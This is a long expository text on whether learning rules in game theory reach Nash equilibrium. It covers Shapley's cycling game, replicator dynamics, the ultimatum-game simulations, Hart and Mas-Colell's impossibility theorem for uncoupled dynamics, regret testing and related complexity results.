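Fictitious play has a better record than this might suggest. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play under this rule approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Koichi Miyasawa proved the same for two-by-two games in 1961. It was natural to conjecture that it works in every game. Lloyd Shapley refuted the conjecture in 1964 with games in which each player has three actions. This is his numerical example:

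| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins by matching Column's number. Column wins by playing 3 against Row's 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average.

Suppose play begins at (1, 1). Column sees Row playing 1 and switches to 3. Row has a record of Column playing 1, so Row keeps playing 1 until 3 becomes more frequent in that record, and then switches to 3. Column responds by switching to 2 and Row follows, then Column switches to 1 and Row follows, which returns them to (1, 1). Each new spell has to outweigh a longer history than the last, and in the long run each lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each time the players return to a given pair of actions, they therefore stay there about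 ten times as long as on the previous visit, so their average play never settles.

Shapley's proof covers a class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, so the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers or on how players break ties. His intuition was that fictitious play fails only in games with elements of both coordination and competition, and that games with two actions per player are too small to have both.

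Exponential weights do no better. In *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues proved that in a version of the game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, even the players' average play moves away from equilibrium exponentially fast. The players converge only if they start with identical probabilities and adjust at the same moderate speed.

Noise can help players learn the equilibrium mixture in this game. The mixture is also a logit QRE at every λ, because all three actions earn the same against it. By my calculation, players who use smoothed best response in small steps return to the mixture after a small disturbance if λ is below 6 and spiral away from it if λ is above 6. So only the less precise of these players can learn the Nash equilibrium exactly.

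### What players gain by missing a mixed equilibrium

The players in Shapley's game earn more by cycling than they would in equilibrium. One player or the other earns 1 in every round of the cycle, and each player's long-run average payoff stays between 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 in equilibrium.

So and Ma show that this is no coincidence. They start from an earlier theorem that no uncoupled rule can reliably reach every Nash equilibrium, and ask which mixed equilibria are still learnable under a weaker standard. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if no small departure from it grows at first order, however the players weight the different directions in which they could improve. It is locally uniformly stable if the same condition holds throughout some region around it.

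Their main theorem is that a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal among nearby strategies, up to strategic equivalence. Weak Pareto optimality means that no joint change would make every player strictly better off. Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs differ between them only by amounts that depend on the other players' actions alone. These amounts can't affect anyone's choices, so a theorem about learning can't depend on them.

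In Game 2, suppose Row's probability of A differs from 2/3 by a, and Column's by b. Leaving out the part of each player's payoff that only the other controls, both players gain 3ab. Both therefore gain if they move in the same direction, so the mixed equilibrium isn't Pareto optimal in the required sense, and by the theorem it can't be locally uniformly stable. In asymmetric matching pennies, if Row's probability differs from p = 1/2 by a and Column's from q = 1/5 by b, Row gains 5ab and Column gains −2ab. They can never both gain, and the equilibrium is uniformly stable. In Shapley's game, both players would gain if Row leaned towards 1 and Column towards an even mixture of 1 and 3.

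The theorem applies only to mixed equilibria. Players can settle firmly on a strict equilibrium that is bad for everyone, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

So and Ma also prove that if a game's only equilibrium is mixed and locally uniformly stable, every kind of smoothed best response can get arbitrarily close to it if play starts near enough. The error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

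The more precise players are, the more slowly they must adjust for play to converge to the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In asymmetric matching pennies, play converges only if the step size η is below about 0.43 at precision λ = 3, 0.05 at λ = 10 and 0.0005 at λ = 100. Making players ten times as precise brings the QRE about ten times closer to Nash equilibrium, but requires steps about a hundred times smaller. Compte's players take a full step each time, so in the same game their play would converge only for λ below about 1.5.

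So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, at least one form of smoothing fails, whatever the step size. They believe almost all forms fail, but they do not prove this.

### How well learning does in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception to the instability of mixed equilibria, but learning in them can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error in fictitious play shrinks like 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, using a game in which each player picks one of n numbers and Row wins 1 from Column if they match. If the players break ties in an unlucky way, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/t^(1/n). With ten numbers, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

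Some learning rules make actual play, as well as average play, converge to equilibrium. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* achieves this in zero-sum games with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a continuous version of the map in Nash's 1951 existence proof.

### Game 1: three rules, three endings

Column's action L strictly dominates R in Game 1, and Column ends up playing L under all the specific rules above, except for errors under smoothed best response. The rules differ in what Row learns about B, which is weakly dominated.

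Under fictitious play, suppose Row starts with a positive prior weight w on R, out of a total prior weight W. After t rounds of seeing only L, Row still expects R with probability w/(W + t). This shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so T always has a higher expected payoff than B, and Row plays T from the first round on. If Row starts with no weight on R, T and B always look equally good, and the outcome depends on how Row breaks the tie.

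Under replicator dynamics, let p be the probability of T and r the probability of R. T earns r more than B, and R earns 1 less than L, so

ṗ = p(1 − p)r and ṙ = −r(1 − r).

The logarithm of Row's odds on T, p/(1 − p), therefore grows at the rate r. So does the logarithm of 1 − r, the probability that Column plays L. The ratio of p/(1 − p) to 1 − r is therefore constant, and it equals 1 ÷ (1/2) = 2 if both players start at even odds. As 1 − r approaches 1, Row's odds on T approach 2 and p approaches 2/3.

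Row starts to learn that T is better, but Column abandons R before Row has fully switched to T. If Row starts by playing T 10% of the time and Column starts by playing each strategy half the time, Row ends up playing T only 18% of the time. Depending on the starting point, Row can end at any mixture of T and B, so replicator dynamics can lead to every equilibrium in which Row randomises.

The no-regret condition alone doesn't exclude B either. If Row always played B, its total regret would equal the number of times Column had played R, so its average regret per round would shrink toward zero once Column settled on L.

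Under smoothed best response, play converges to the logit QRE from any starting point. With λ = 10, small steps and both players starting at even odds, Row's probability of T first rises to about 79%, then falls back to almost exactly 1/2 as Column stops playing R.

Replicator dynamics and QRE give different answers here because they correspond to different ways of weighting past payoffs. *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2015) studies players who use exponential weights but gradually discount old payoffs. If they discount at rate δ, the discounted total yₐ for action a changes at rate πₐ − δyₐ, where πₐ is the action's current payoff, and comes to rest at πₐ/δ. The player then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(πₐ/δ), a logit response with λ = 1/δ.

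If Row and Column never forget, Row ends up playing T two thirds of the time. If they forget, even very slowly, Row eventually forgets the early rounds in which B did badly and goes back to playing T about half the time.

### Learning to refuse money

Game 1 is a small example of a problem that arises whenever one player's threat goes untested. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies this problem in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a responder part of a pie and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Here the pie has 40 slices, the proposer must offer at least 1, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. For every number from 1 to 40, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer offers that many slices and the responder accepts nothing less. Only the equilibrium with an offer of 1 is subgame perfect, because a responder who is offered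 1 slice does better to accept it than to get nothing.

Gale and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics for one population of proposers and another of responders. When each population started with all 40 strategies equally common, proposers ended up offering 9.

This could be an artefact of the replicator equation. Low offers die out, and then nothing punishes responders for being willing to refuse them. So Gale and colleagues added noise. In each population, a fraction δ of the learners mistake the game for a different one and pick up a strategy at random, which keeps every strategy alive, much as Selten's trembles do. The share of strategy i then changes at the rate

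ẋᵢ = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(θᵢ − xᵢ),

where θᵢ is the probability that a confused learner picks up strategy i. With a noise level of 1% among proposers, the simulations ended as follows:

| Noise among responders | Final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 9 |

Only when responders were much less noisy than proposers did play reach the subgame perfect equilibrium.

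The paper explains this with a smaller game. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if the responder refuses. Suppose nearly all proposers make high offers, and a share y of responders would accept a low one. Accepting is better than refusing only when a low offer arrives, so the pressure on responders to accept is proportional to the number of low offers, which come only from confused proposers. Confusion among responders pulls them back towards half accepting and half refusing.

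Let y be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A low offer then earns the proposer 3y on average and a high offer earns 2, so proposers keep making high offers as long as y is below 2/3. Gale and colleagues showed that play can settle on high offers if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, about 53% of responders would accept a low offer, which would earn the proposer about 1.59. Only the ratio of the two noise levels matters, so the result holds however small the noise becomes.

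Responders might well be noisier, since they have less to lose. At the subgame perfect equilibrium, a responder in the larger game who refuses an offer gives up one of 40 slices. When Gale and colleagues assumed that people are more careful when more is at stake, the final offer was 9 for every noise setting they tried. They also varied the starting point, and when offers and demands both began at 10 or more, play ended with an offer of 9 or 10.

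The paper warns against taking the number 9 seriously, because it depends on what confused players do. If confused responders are more likely to accept low offers, the final offer falls. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a successful low offer in the smaller game paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average even when half the responders refused. Play would then reach the subgame perfect equilibrium whatever the noise levels, as long as confused responders were equally likely to accept or refuse.

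This result also depends on responders reacting weakly to weak incentives. If they switched completely to the better action however small its advantage, as in fictitious play, they would all learn to accept from the few low offers that noise produces. Gale and colleagues expect rare random shocks to move play to the subgame perfect equilibrium eventually, but they guess that this takes too long to matter in experiments.

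### The learning rule behind each concept

Each of the three equilibrium concepts describes where some learning rule comes to rest.

Under replicator dynamics, every Nash equilibrium is a resting point, and if play starts with every action in use and settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may use a weakly dominated strategy, as in Game 1.

If two players use fictitious play, start with some weight on every action, and settle on a pair of pure strategies, that pair is a perfect equilibrium. Their beliefs always give every action a positive probability and approach the strategies they have settled on. Each player's action is a best response to those beliefs in every round, so the beliefs serve as the sequence of trembles in Selten's definition.

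The converse also holds, by the same blending argument that showed undominated equilibria of two-player games to be perfect. If each player's prior weights match a fully mixed strategy against which their equilibrium action is a best response, that action stays a best response as they observe the opponent's equilibrium action. Players who break ties in its favour will therefore play the equilibrium from the first round. So in two-player games, the pure perfect equilibria are exactly the pairs of actions on which fictitious play can settle when players' priors give every action positive weight.

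The logit QRE are the resting points of smoothed best response in every game and at every λ, because the same equation defines both. But players need not reach a resting point. In Shapley's game, the even mixture is a Nash equilibrium, a perfect equilibrium and a QRE at every λ, yet players who use smoothed best response with λ above 6 drift away from it.

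## Is there a learning rule that reaches Nash equilibrium in every game?

Every rule in the previous section fails to reach equilibrium in some game. Fictitious play cycles in Shapley's game, and replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium of matching pennies. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no rule of the usual kind reaches equilibrium in every game.

### What an uncoupled rule may use

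Suppose the players' mixed strategies x change continuously over time. If we let a rule use any information at all, it is easy to find one that works. In a game with a single equilibrium x*, players can simply head for it:

ẋ = x* − x.

But nobody can follow this rule without knowing x*, and x* depends on everyone's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, therefore consider only uncoupled rules, which have the form

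ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

Player i can see everyone's current strategies and can use their own payoffs uᵢ in any way, but can't use the other players' payoffs. So if player i has the same payoffs in two games, and everyone is currently playing the same strategies in both, player i must adjust in the same way in both.

### Jordan's game

The proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. With only two options, the three players can't all succeed, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

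Now change the payoffs slightly, so that player i earns aᵢ instead of 1 for showing heads when the next player shows tails. If the next player shows heads with probability p, player i earns aᵢ(1 − p) from heads and p from tails. These are equal when

p = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ).

Player 1's equilibrium probability therefore depends on player 3's payoffs. It is 0.50 if a₃ = 1 and 0.55 if a₃ is about 1.22.

Suppose some uncoupled rule led to equilibrium in Jordan's game and in all these variants. If player 1 has drifted to 0.55 in Jordan's game while the other two are still at 0.50, player 1 should move back. But in the variant with a₃ = 1.22, the same position is the equilibrium, so the rule must keep player 1 there. Player 1 has the same payoffs and sees the same behaviour in both games, so player 1 must also stay at 0.55 in Jordan's game.

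The same argument works for each of the three players and for every probability close to 0.50. So near the equilibrium, how far a player's own probability is from its equilibrium value does not affect how fast that probability changes.

The Jacobian is a three-by-three table of the effects of small departures. The entry in row i and column j is the change in player i's speed when player j's probability rises slightly. We have just found that the diagonal entries are all zero. The table's eigenvalues are the rates at which departures grow or shrink and, as in the previous section, they add up to the sum of the diagonal. That sum is zero here, so the eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts, and play doesn't reliably return after a small disturbance.

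We can say more by changing a₂ and a₃ together. This puts the equilibrium at any nearby position where player 2 is at 0.50, without touching player 1's payoffs. So player 3's probability doesn't affect player 1's speed either. Only one entry in each row can now differ from zero. Calling these entries c, d and e, every eigenvalue μ satisfies

μ³ = cde.

If cde isn't zero, the three eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, and at least one has a positive real part, so some departures grow. If cde is zero, all the eigenvalues are zero. Hart and Mas-Colell rule out that case by requiring small departures to die out at an exponential rate.

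The proof uses only games with payoffs arbitrarily close to those of Jordan's game, so the result still holds if we exclude a few unusual games. But the proof assumes that the learning rule is smooth and deterministic, and that players respond only to the current strategies.

If players have infinitely many actions, uncoupled rules can't always reach a strict equilibrium either. In the paper's other example, two players each choose a point in a disc. When the other's point is near the centre, each player wants to choose a point in the same direction from the centre but twice as far out. The only equilibrium has both players choosing the centre, and it is strict. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium both in this game and in all games close to it.

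### Missing information, not irrationality

Earlier proofs that learning can fail, starting with Shapley's, assumed that players move towards actions with higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't need this assumption, so it also applies to players whose rules are extremely complicated or make no attempt to raise their payoffs. The obstacle is that players don't know each other's payoffs.

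In Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's choices must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled player has exactly this information. The information therefore makes equilibrium the only consistent state, but it does not guarantee that players will find it.

The restriction matters less when players can work out the others' payoffs from their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, Row can do this by reversing the sign of Row's own payoffs. As the previous section showed, some uncoupled rules converge in these games.

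Uncoupled players can also reach correlated equilibrium in every game. A pattern of joint play is a correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by replacing one action with another whenever the pattern calls for the first. Tossing a coin to choose between (A, A) and (B, B) in Game 2 is an example.

One rule that reaches it is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000 and which Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, reviews. A player who has just played action j looks back at all the rounds in which they played j. For every other action k, they work out how much more they would have earned by playing k in those rounds, and divide by the total number of rounds so far. If the result R(j, k) is positive, they switch to k in the next round with probability

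R(j, k)/μ,

where μ is a constant large enough to keep the switching probabilities below 1 in total. Otherwise they play j again.

If all these regrets fall to zero for every player, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium by definition. Each player can calculate and reduce their own regrets without knowing anybody else's payoffs. Nash equilibrium also requires the players' choices to be independent, and players can't tell from their own regrets whether they are. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, only half seriously, that the coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

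Under regret matching, only the long-run frequencies of play converge. In Talebi's simulations of Matching Pennies, the frequencies over the whole run settle down, but averages over a moving window of 200 rounds keep shifting.

### Searching at random

The 2003 theorem doesn't cover players who randomise or remember the past. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies such players in games played round by round. Each player sees everyone's actions but still knows only their own payoffs.

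An obvious idea is to try actions at random until play hits an equilibrium, and then stop. But nobody can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each player can check only whether their own action is a best response. This game shows why players need to remember more than the last round:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

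The only equilibrium in pure strategies is (Z, Z). In every cell, at least one player is already choosing a best response. That player has to repeat the action, because the other player's payoffs, which they don't know, could make this cell the game's only pure equilibrium. At (X, Z), for example, Row gets 1, the most Row can get against Z, so Row stays at X and play can't move to (Z, Z). The same happens whenever exactly one player is choosing Z. If neither is, at most one can change actions, so they can't both switch to Z at once. Players who start anywhere other than (Z, Z) therefore never reach it.

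Players who remember only the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium in any game that has one. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, a player repeats their action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise, they choose completely at random. Once players happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there forever. From any other position they have some chance of getting there within three rounds, so they eventually do. The repetition works as a signal for players to check their own actions, and any player who could do better goes back to choosing at random.

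In the game above this takes about 100 rounds on average. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of action combinations. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, so if there is only one pure equilibrium they need about a million rounds. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour later showed that under any uncoupled rule, the amount of information players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, whereas for correlated equilibrium it grows only polynomially.

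Players also give up much of what we would ordinarily call learning. Suppose Row has a strictly dominant action and Column alternates between two actions. No round ever repeats the one before, so Row goes on choosing at random forever and often picks a dominated action. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that making players more sensible would ruin the search. If players in Jordan's game never choose the action that is currently worse, they play best responses, which don't converge there.

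### Searching for mixed equilibria

To find a mixed equilibrium, players can apply the same idea to blocks of K rounds. If the last two blocks were identical, each player looks at how often everyone chose each action within the block. A player whose frequencies are close to a best response to the others' frequencies continues the pattern, and anyone else goes back to choosing at random. The frequencies eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in every game but, as with fictitious play, the sequence of actions may not look like one. In Matching Pennies, both players could show heads and then both show tails, over and over. Row would win every round, but both would continue because each shows heads half the time, which is a best response to the other's frequencies.

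Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by having players occasionally repeat their last action instead of moving on, which shifts their patterns relative to each other until they become independent. But they also proved that no rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds can make players' probabilities in each round converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game. Players need a memory they can stop updating to achieve that. Once a block passes the test, they store its frequencies and play them as mixed strategies from then on. They reach an approximate equilibrium, but they have stopped learning and won't react if someone later changes strategy.

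Random search tends to reach different equilibria from ordinary learning. In Game 2, with blocks of three rounds, each player can order the mixed equilibrium's two As and one B in three ways, so two players can do so in nine. There is only one way to play (A, A) throughout, and one way to play (B, B). The search is therefore much more likely to end at the mixed equilibrium, which ordinary learning rules avoid.

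### Regret testing

Regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 2006, requires even less information. Players don't see one another's actions and don't need to know that they have an opponent. Each player picks a mixed strategy and uses it for a long stretch of rounds, occasionally trying other actions. At the end of the stretch, the player compares the average payoff from each action they tried with the average payoff from the mixed strategy. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise they keep the old one.

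Foster and Young proved that in any finite two-player game, players who use this method are close to a Nash equilibrium nearly all of the time. But they never stay there permanently, because an unlucky run of experiments eventually makes someone abandon a good strategy, and the search starts again. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that players who see only their own payoffs can't easily avoid this, because they have to keep experimenting even when they seem to be in equilibrium, to check whether they are.

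*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) cites a result by Yakov Babichenko that no learning rule based only on a player's own payoffs leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, even if a negligible set of games is excluded. Such rules can lead to approximate equilibria.

### Players who look ahead

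Players can also reach mixed equilibria without randomising their search, if they keep track of something besides their current strategies. In Jordan's game, suppose each player raises the probability of their better action at a speed equal to half the difference between the two payoffs. Game theorists call this gradient play. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the players' departures from 0.50, then

ḋ₁ = −d₂, ḋ₂ = −d₃ and ḋ₃ = −d₁.

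The eigenvalues are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i, so departures spiral outwards, as the theorem leads us to expect.

Now let each player keep a smoothed record z of their payoffs p, which follows

ż = λ(p − z).

When payoffs are rising, the record lags behind them, so λ(p − z) is a good estimate of how fast they are changing. A player who responds to

p + γλ(p − z)

instead of p is responding to a forecast of their payoffs γ units of time ahead. If λ = 50 and γ = 1, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and players in Jordan's game return to equilibrium after small disturbances. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that anticipation of this kind gets round the 2003 theorem.

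The rule is still uncoupled, so a player's own departure from equilibrium still doesn't affect how fast that player's probability changes. But the system now has six variables, three probabilities and three records. Each record moves back towards current payoffs, which adds −50 to the diagonal of the Jacobian. The eigenvalues therefore add up to −150 instead of zero, so their sum no longer rules out all of them having negative real parts.

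Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate interactions with each of the others. They proved that for any equilibrium of such a game that uses every action and is isolated from other equilibria, there is a learning rule with extra internal state that leads to it from nearby starting points. The same rule works in games with slightly different payoffs. In one of their simulations of Jordan's game, only one player needed the extra state, while the other two used ordinary gradient play. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended the result to finite games in general, under a regularity condition that almost all of them meet, and to a modified version of replicator dynamics.

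No single rule reaches every equilibrium, even though each equilibrium has some rule that reaches it. Toonsi and Shamma show that any linear rule of this kind that works in Jordan's game fails when player 1's payoffs are multiplied by a suitable positive number. With λ = 50 and γ = 1, the rule above works if that number is between about 1/8 and 7, and fails outside that range. Rescaling doesn't move the equilibrium, but it makes player 1 react more or less strongly.

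Their second paper gives a pair of four-player games and shows that no single rule can make the equilibrium stable in both. Each player has the same payoff table in both games, so, as in Jordan's game, players can't tell from their own payoffs which game they are in. In one game the players form a cycle, with each one's payoff depending on the next player, while in the other they form two pairs. Each player has four actions and chooses each of them a quarter of the time in equilibrium. The Jacobians for the two games differ only by an odd number of swapped columns, so their determinants have opposite signs. Stability requires all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which is possible for only one sign of the determinant, determined by the size of the Jacobian. So the equilibrium can be stable in at most one of the games.

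Reaching some equilibria, such as Game 2's mixed equilibrium, also requires an unreasonable kind of learner. Toonsi and Shamma show that players using higher-order gradient play can reach the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two coordination game only if their internal state is unstable. If we gave such a player a constant payoff for each action, such as 3 for one and 2 for the other, the internal state could grow without limit, and the player might never settle on the better action. The theorems also don't cover how players would find suitable values for the rule's parameters.

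### What if players know everybody's payoffs?

We might expect the difficulty to disappear if players know the whole game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, a version of which appeared in a journal in 2023, drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled, and still prove an impossibility theorem. They use this game, which Kohlberg and Mertens had studied:

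| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game's Nash equilibria form a loop with six sides. Its corners are, in order, (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Middle, Right), (Middle, Centre), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Left), and each side consists of the mixtures between two neighbouring corners.

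The proof is topological. The set of all pairs of mixed strategies is solid, while a loop surrounds a hole. If a continuous rule led all play to the loop as a single destination, it would shrink a solid object onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. So some starting points must lead elsewhere. Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria. This version holds for a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly chosen game has some chance of being in that set.

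They use a strict definition of convergence: the Nash equilibria must be exactly the points to which play can return if we allow arbitrarily small nudges along the way. This excludes a simple rule that reaches equilibrium from everywhere by heading straight for (Top, Left) and slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. Under that rule, every point on the loop is at rest, so tiny nudges can carry play along the loop and then off it, and the rule brings it back across the middle. Play can therefore return to points in the middle that aren't equilibria, so the rule doesn't meet the definition. (Top, Left) is the game's only perfect equilibrium, since Top and Left weakly dominate the other actions, so Selten's players have no reason to accept the other equilibria on the loop.

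Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) find in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem needs this strict form of convergence and that its game is degenerate. In a degenerate game, exact ties among payoffs give some mixed strategy more best responses than usual. Almost all games have no such ties, and in every one of them some rule leads to equilibrium.

Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that work. In the first, play always heads in a straight line for one chosen equilibrium. In the second, play heads for the equilibrium assigned to its region of the strategy space. In Game 2, for example, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of choosing A. Play could head for (A, A) when p + q is above 4/3, for (B, B) when it is below, and for the mixed equilibrium when it is exactly 4/3.

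### The cost of a single step

These hardly count as learning rules, because players have to know an equilibrium before they start. Biggar and colleagues formalize this objection by asking whether players can compute each step efficiently, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is thought to be harder than that. The problems that reduce to it form the class PPAD, and most computer scientists believe that PPAD is different from P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently.

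One conjecture is that if some learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, and players can compute each step efficiently, then P equals PPAD. If the conjecture is true and P does not equal PPAD, no such rule exists, which would explain why nobody has found one.

Computing one step of a learning rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is provably at least as hard as finding an equilibrium. The first step gives a line on which the equilibrium lies, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. With two players, each condition for equilibrium becomes a quadratic inequality in one unknown, the position along the line.

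For the second family, they proved that efficient steps would imply NP = RP, another collapse that few computer scientists expect. Their proof uses the line from a random starting point in the direction of its first step. If an equilibrium lies on that line, the game almost certainly has only one; otherwise, it has several. Efficient steps would therefore give a fast randomized test for whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard problem.

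Their third result covers any rule whose progress can be tracked by a number that changes in one direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If players could efficiently compute both the steps and this number, PPAD would equal CLS, which computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

The general conjecture remains unproved, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it is difficult. Even if a rule's steps are easy to compute, following it may not be an easy way to find an equilibrium, because play might take exponentially many steps to reach one. They imagine an investigator who tries to find an equilibrium by asking which way the rule moves from various points. An adversary can answer with tiny steps that the investigator could have worked out alone, and later complete the answers into a rule that converges. Such questions don't help the investigator, so a proof will need another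 method.

Hart and Mas-Colell's random search is consistent with these results. Each step is trivial to compute, so its running time depends on how many steps it takes. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture applies to it, because both concern deterministic rules.

### Players who start with beliefs

A Bayesian player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use in the repeated game, updates it after each round, and always plays a best response to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) shows that such players eventually predict one another accurately and play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. By the folk theorem, there are still a great many equilibria they could reach.

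The theorem requires that the players' beliefs not rule out what actually happens. The condition holds, for instance, if everyone gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are using. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the condition is much harder to satisfy than it looks. If players' beliefs allow for a reasonably varied set of strategies, the best response to those beliefs tends to fall outside the set.

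Fictitious play is a simple example. Each player acts like a Bayesian who is sure that the other player uses the same mixed strategy in every round, but unsure which one. When both players believe this, they switch back and forth as their estimates change instead of using a fixed mixture, so each does something that the other considers impossible.

Foster and Young showed in 2001 that when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players never learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the other player sees the action and may change their behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. Kalai and Lehrer avoid this problem by assuming that players' initial beliefs don't rule out how the others will actually play.

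### What follows for a single equilibrium

None of these theorems shows that a particular equilibrium can't be learned. In Jordan's game, for example, a simple uncoupled rule reaches the equilibrium from every starting point. Each player moves steadily towards showing heads half the time, whatever their payoffs and whatever the others do. The rule fails if a change in somebody's payoffs moves the equilibrium, because the players still move towards showing heads half the time.

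So a rule's failure to reach an equilibrium doesn't show that the equilibrium is defective, since another rule may reach it. The existence of a rule that reaches an equilibrium isn't enough to defend it either, because the rule may have been designed to reach it. We learn more by asking what information a rule needs, how long it takes, and how it behaves in other games. At least among rules that use gradient play with extra internal state, those that reach the mixed equilibrium of Game 2 behave badly in other games.

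The theorems weaken Nash's mass-action argument as a general defence of Nash equilibrium. That argument gives a reason to expect equilibrium in every game only if experience always leads players to one, and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem shows that smooth adjustment without knowledge of the other players' payoffs can't guarantee this.

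## Can a learning rule be designed so that a chosen equilibrium never arises?

A learning rule that never leads to a given equilibrium is easy to design. In Game 2, a player who always chooses B will never end up at (A, A), but this player ignores everything that happens and so doesn't really learn. Rules that respond sensibly to payoffs and still avoid the equilibrium are harder to find. How much payoff a player loses by using such a rule depends mainly on whether the equilibrium is strict.

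### Breaking ties

In Game 1, the only perfect equilibrium has Row playing T and Column playing L. Suppose Row starts with B and then always plays a best response to Column's last move, choosing B when T and B tie. L is strictly dominant for Column, so Column plays it in every round. T and B both earn Row 1 against L, so Row always plays B. The perfect equilibrium never arises, though Row would earn no more there.

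If Column plays R by accident in 1% of rounds, Row loses about one point every hundred rounds compared with always playing T. Row switches to T only for the round after each slip, which is usually too late, and then goes back to B. The loss is smaller if slips are rarer.

We could just as well make Row break ties towards T, and then (B, L) would never arise. A player with a longer memory may not face a tie at all, as we saw with fictitious play.

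Tie-breaking can help a player avoid any equilibrium that isn't strict, because at least one player has another strategy that does equally well while the others keep their strategies fixed. But the others may change their strategies in response. In Kreps's game from the section on perfection, breaking the tie towards Top makes Column switch to Right, and Row's payoff falls from 10 to 5. In Game 1, the rule leaves Row no worse off only because Column prefers L whatever Row does.

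If everyone played a strict equilibrium in the last round, each player's only best response is to play it again. Players who best-respond to the last round therefore stay there forever, however they break ties. To make them leave, we have to add something to the rule.

### Adding rare mistakes

The best-known addition is a small chance of error. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread, but random changes of strategy, called mutations, keep occurring. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, describe a simple version. In each round, every player chooses one action to use against everyone else. Players choose a best response to what the others did in the last round, but with a small probability ε do the opposite.

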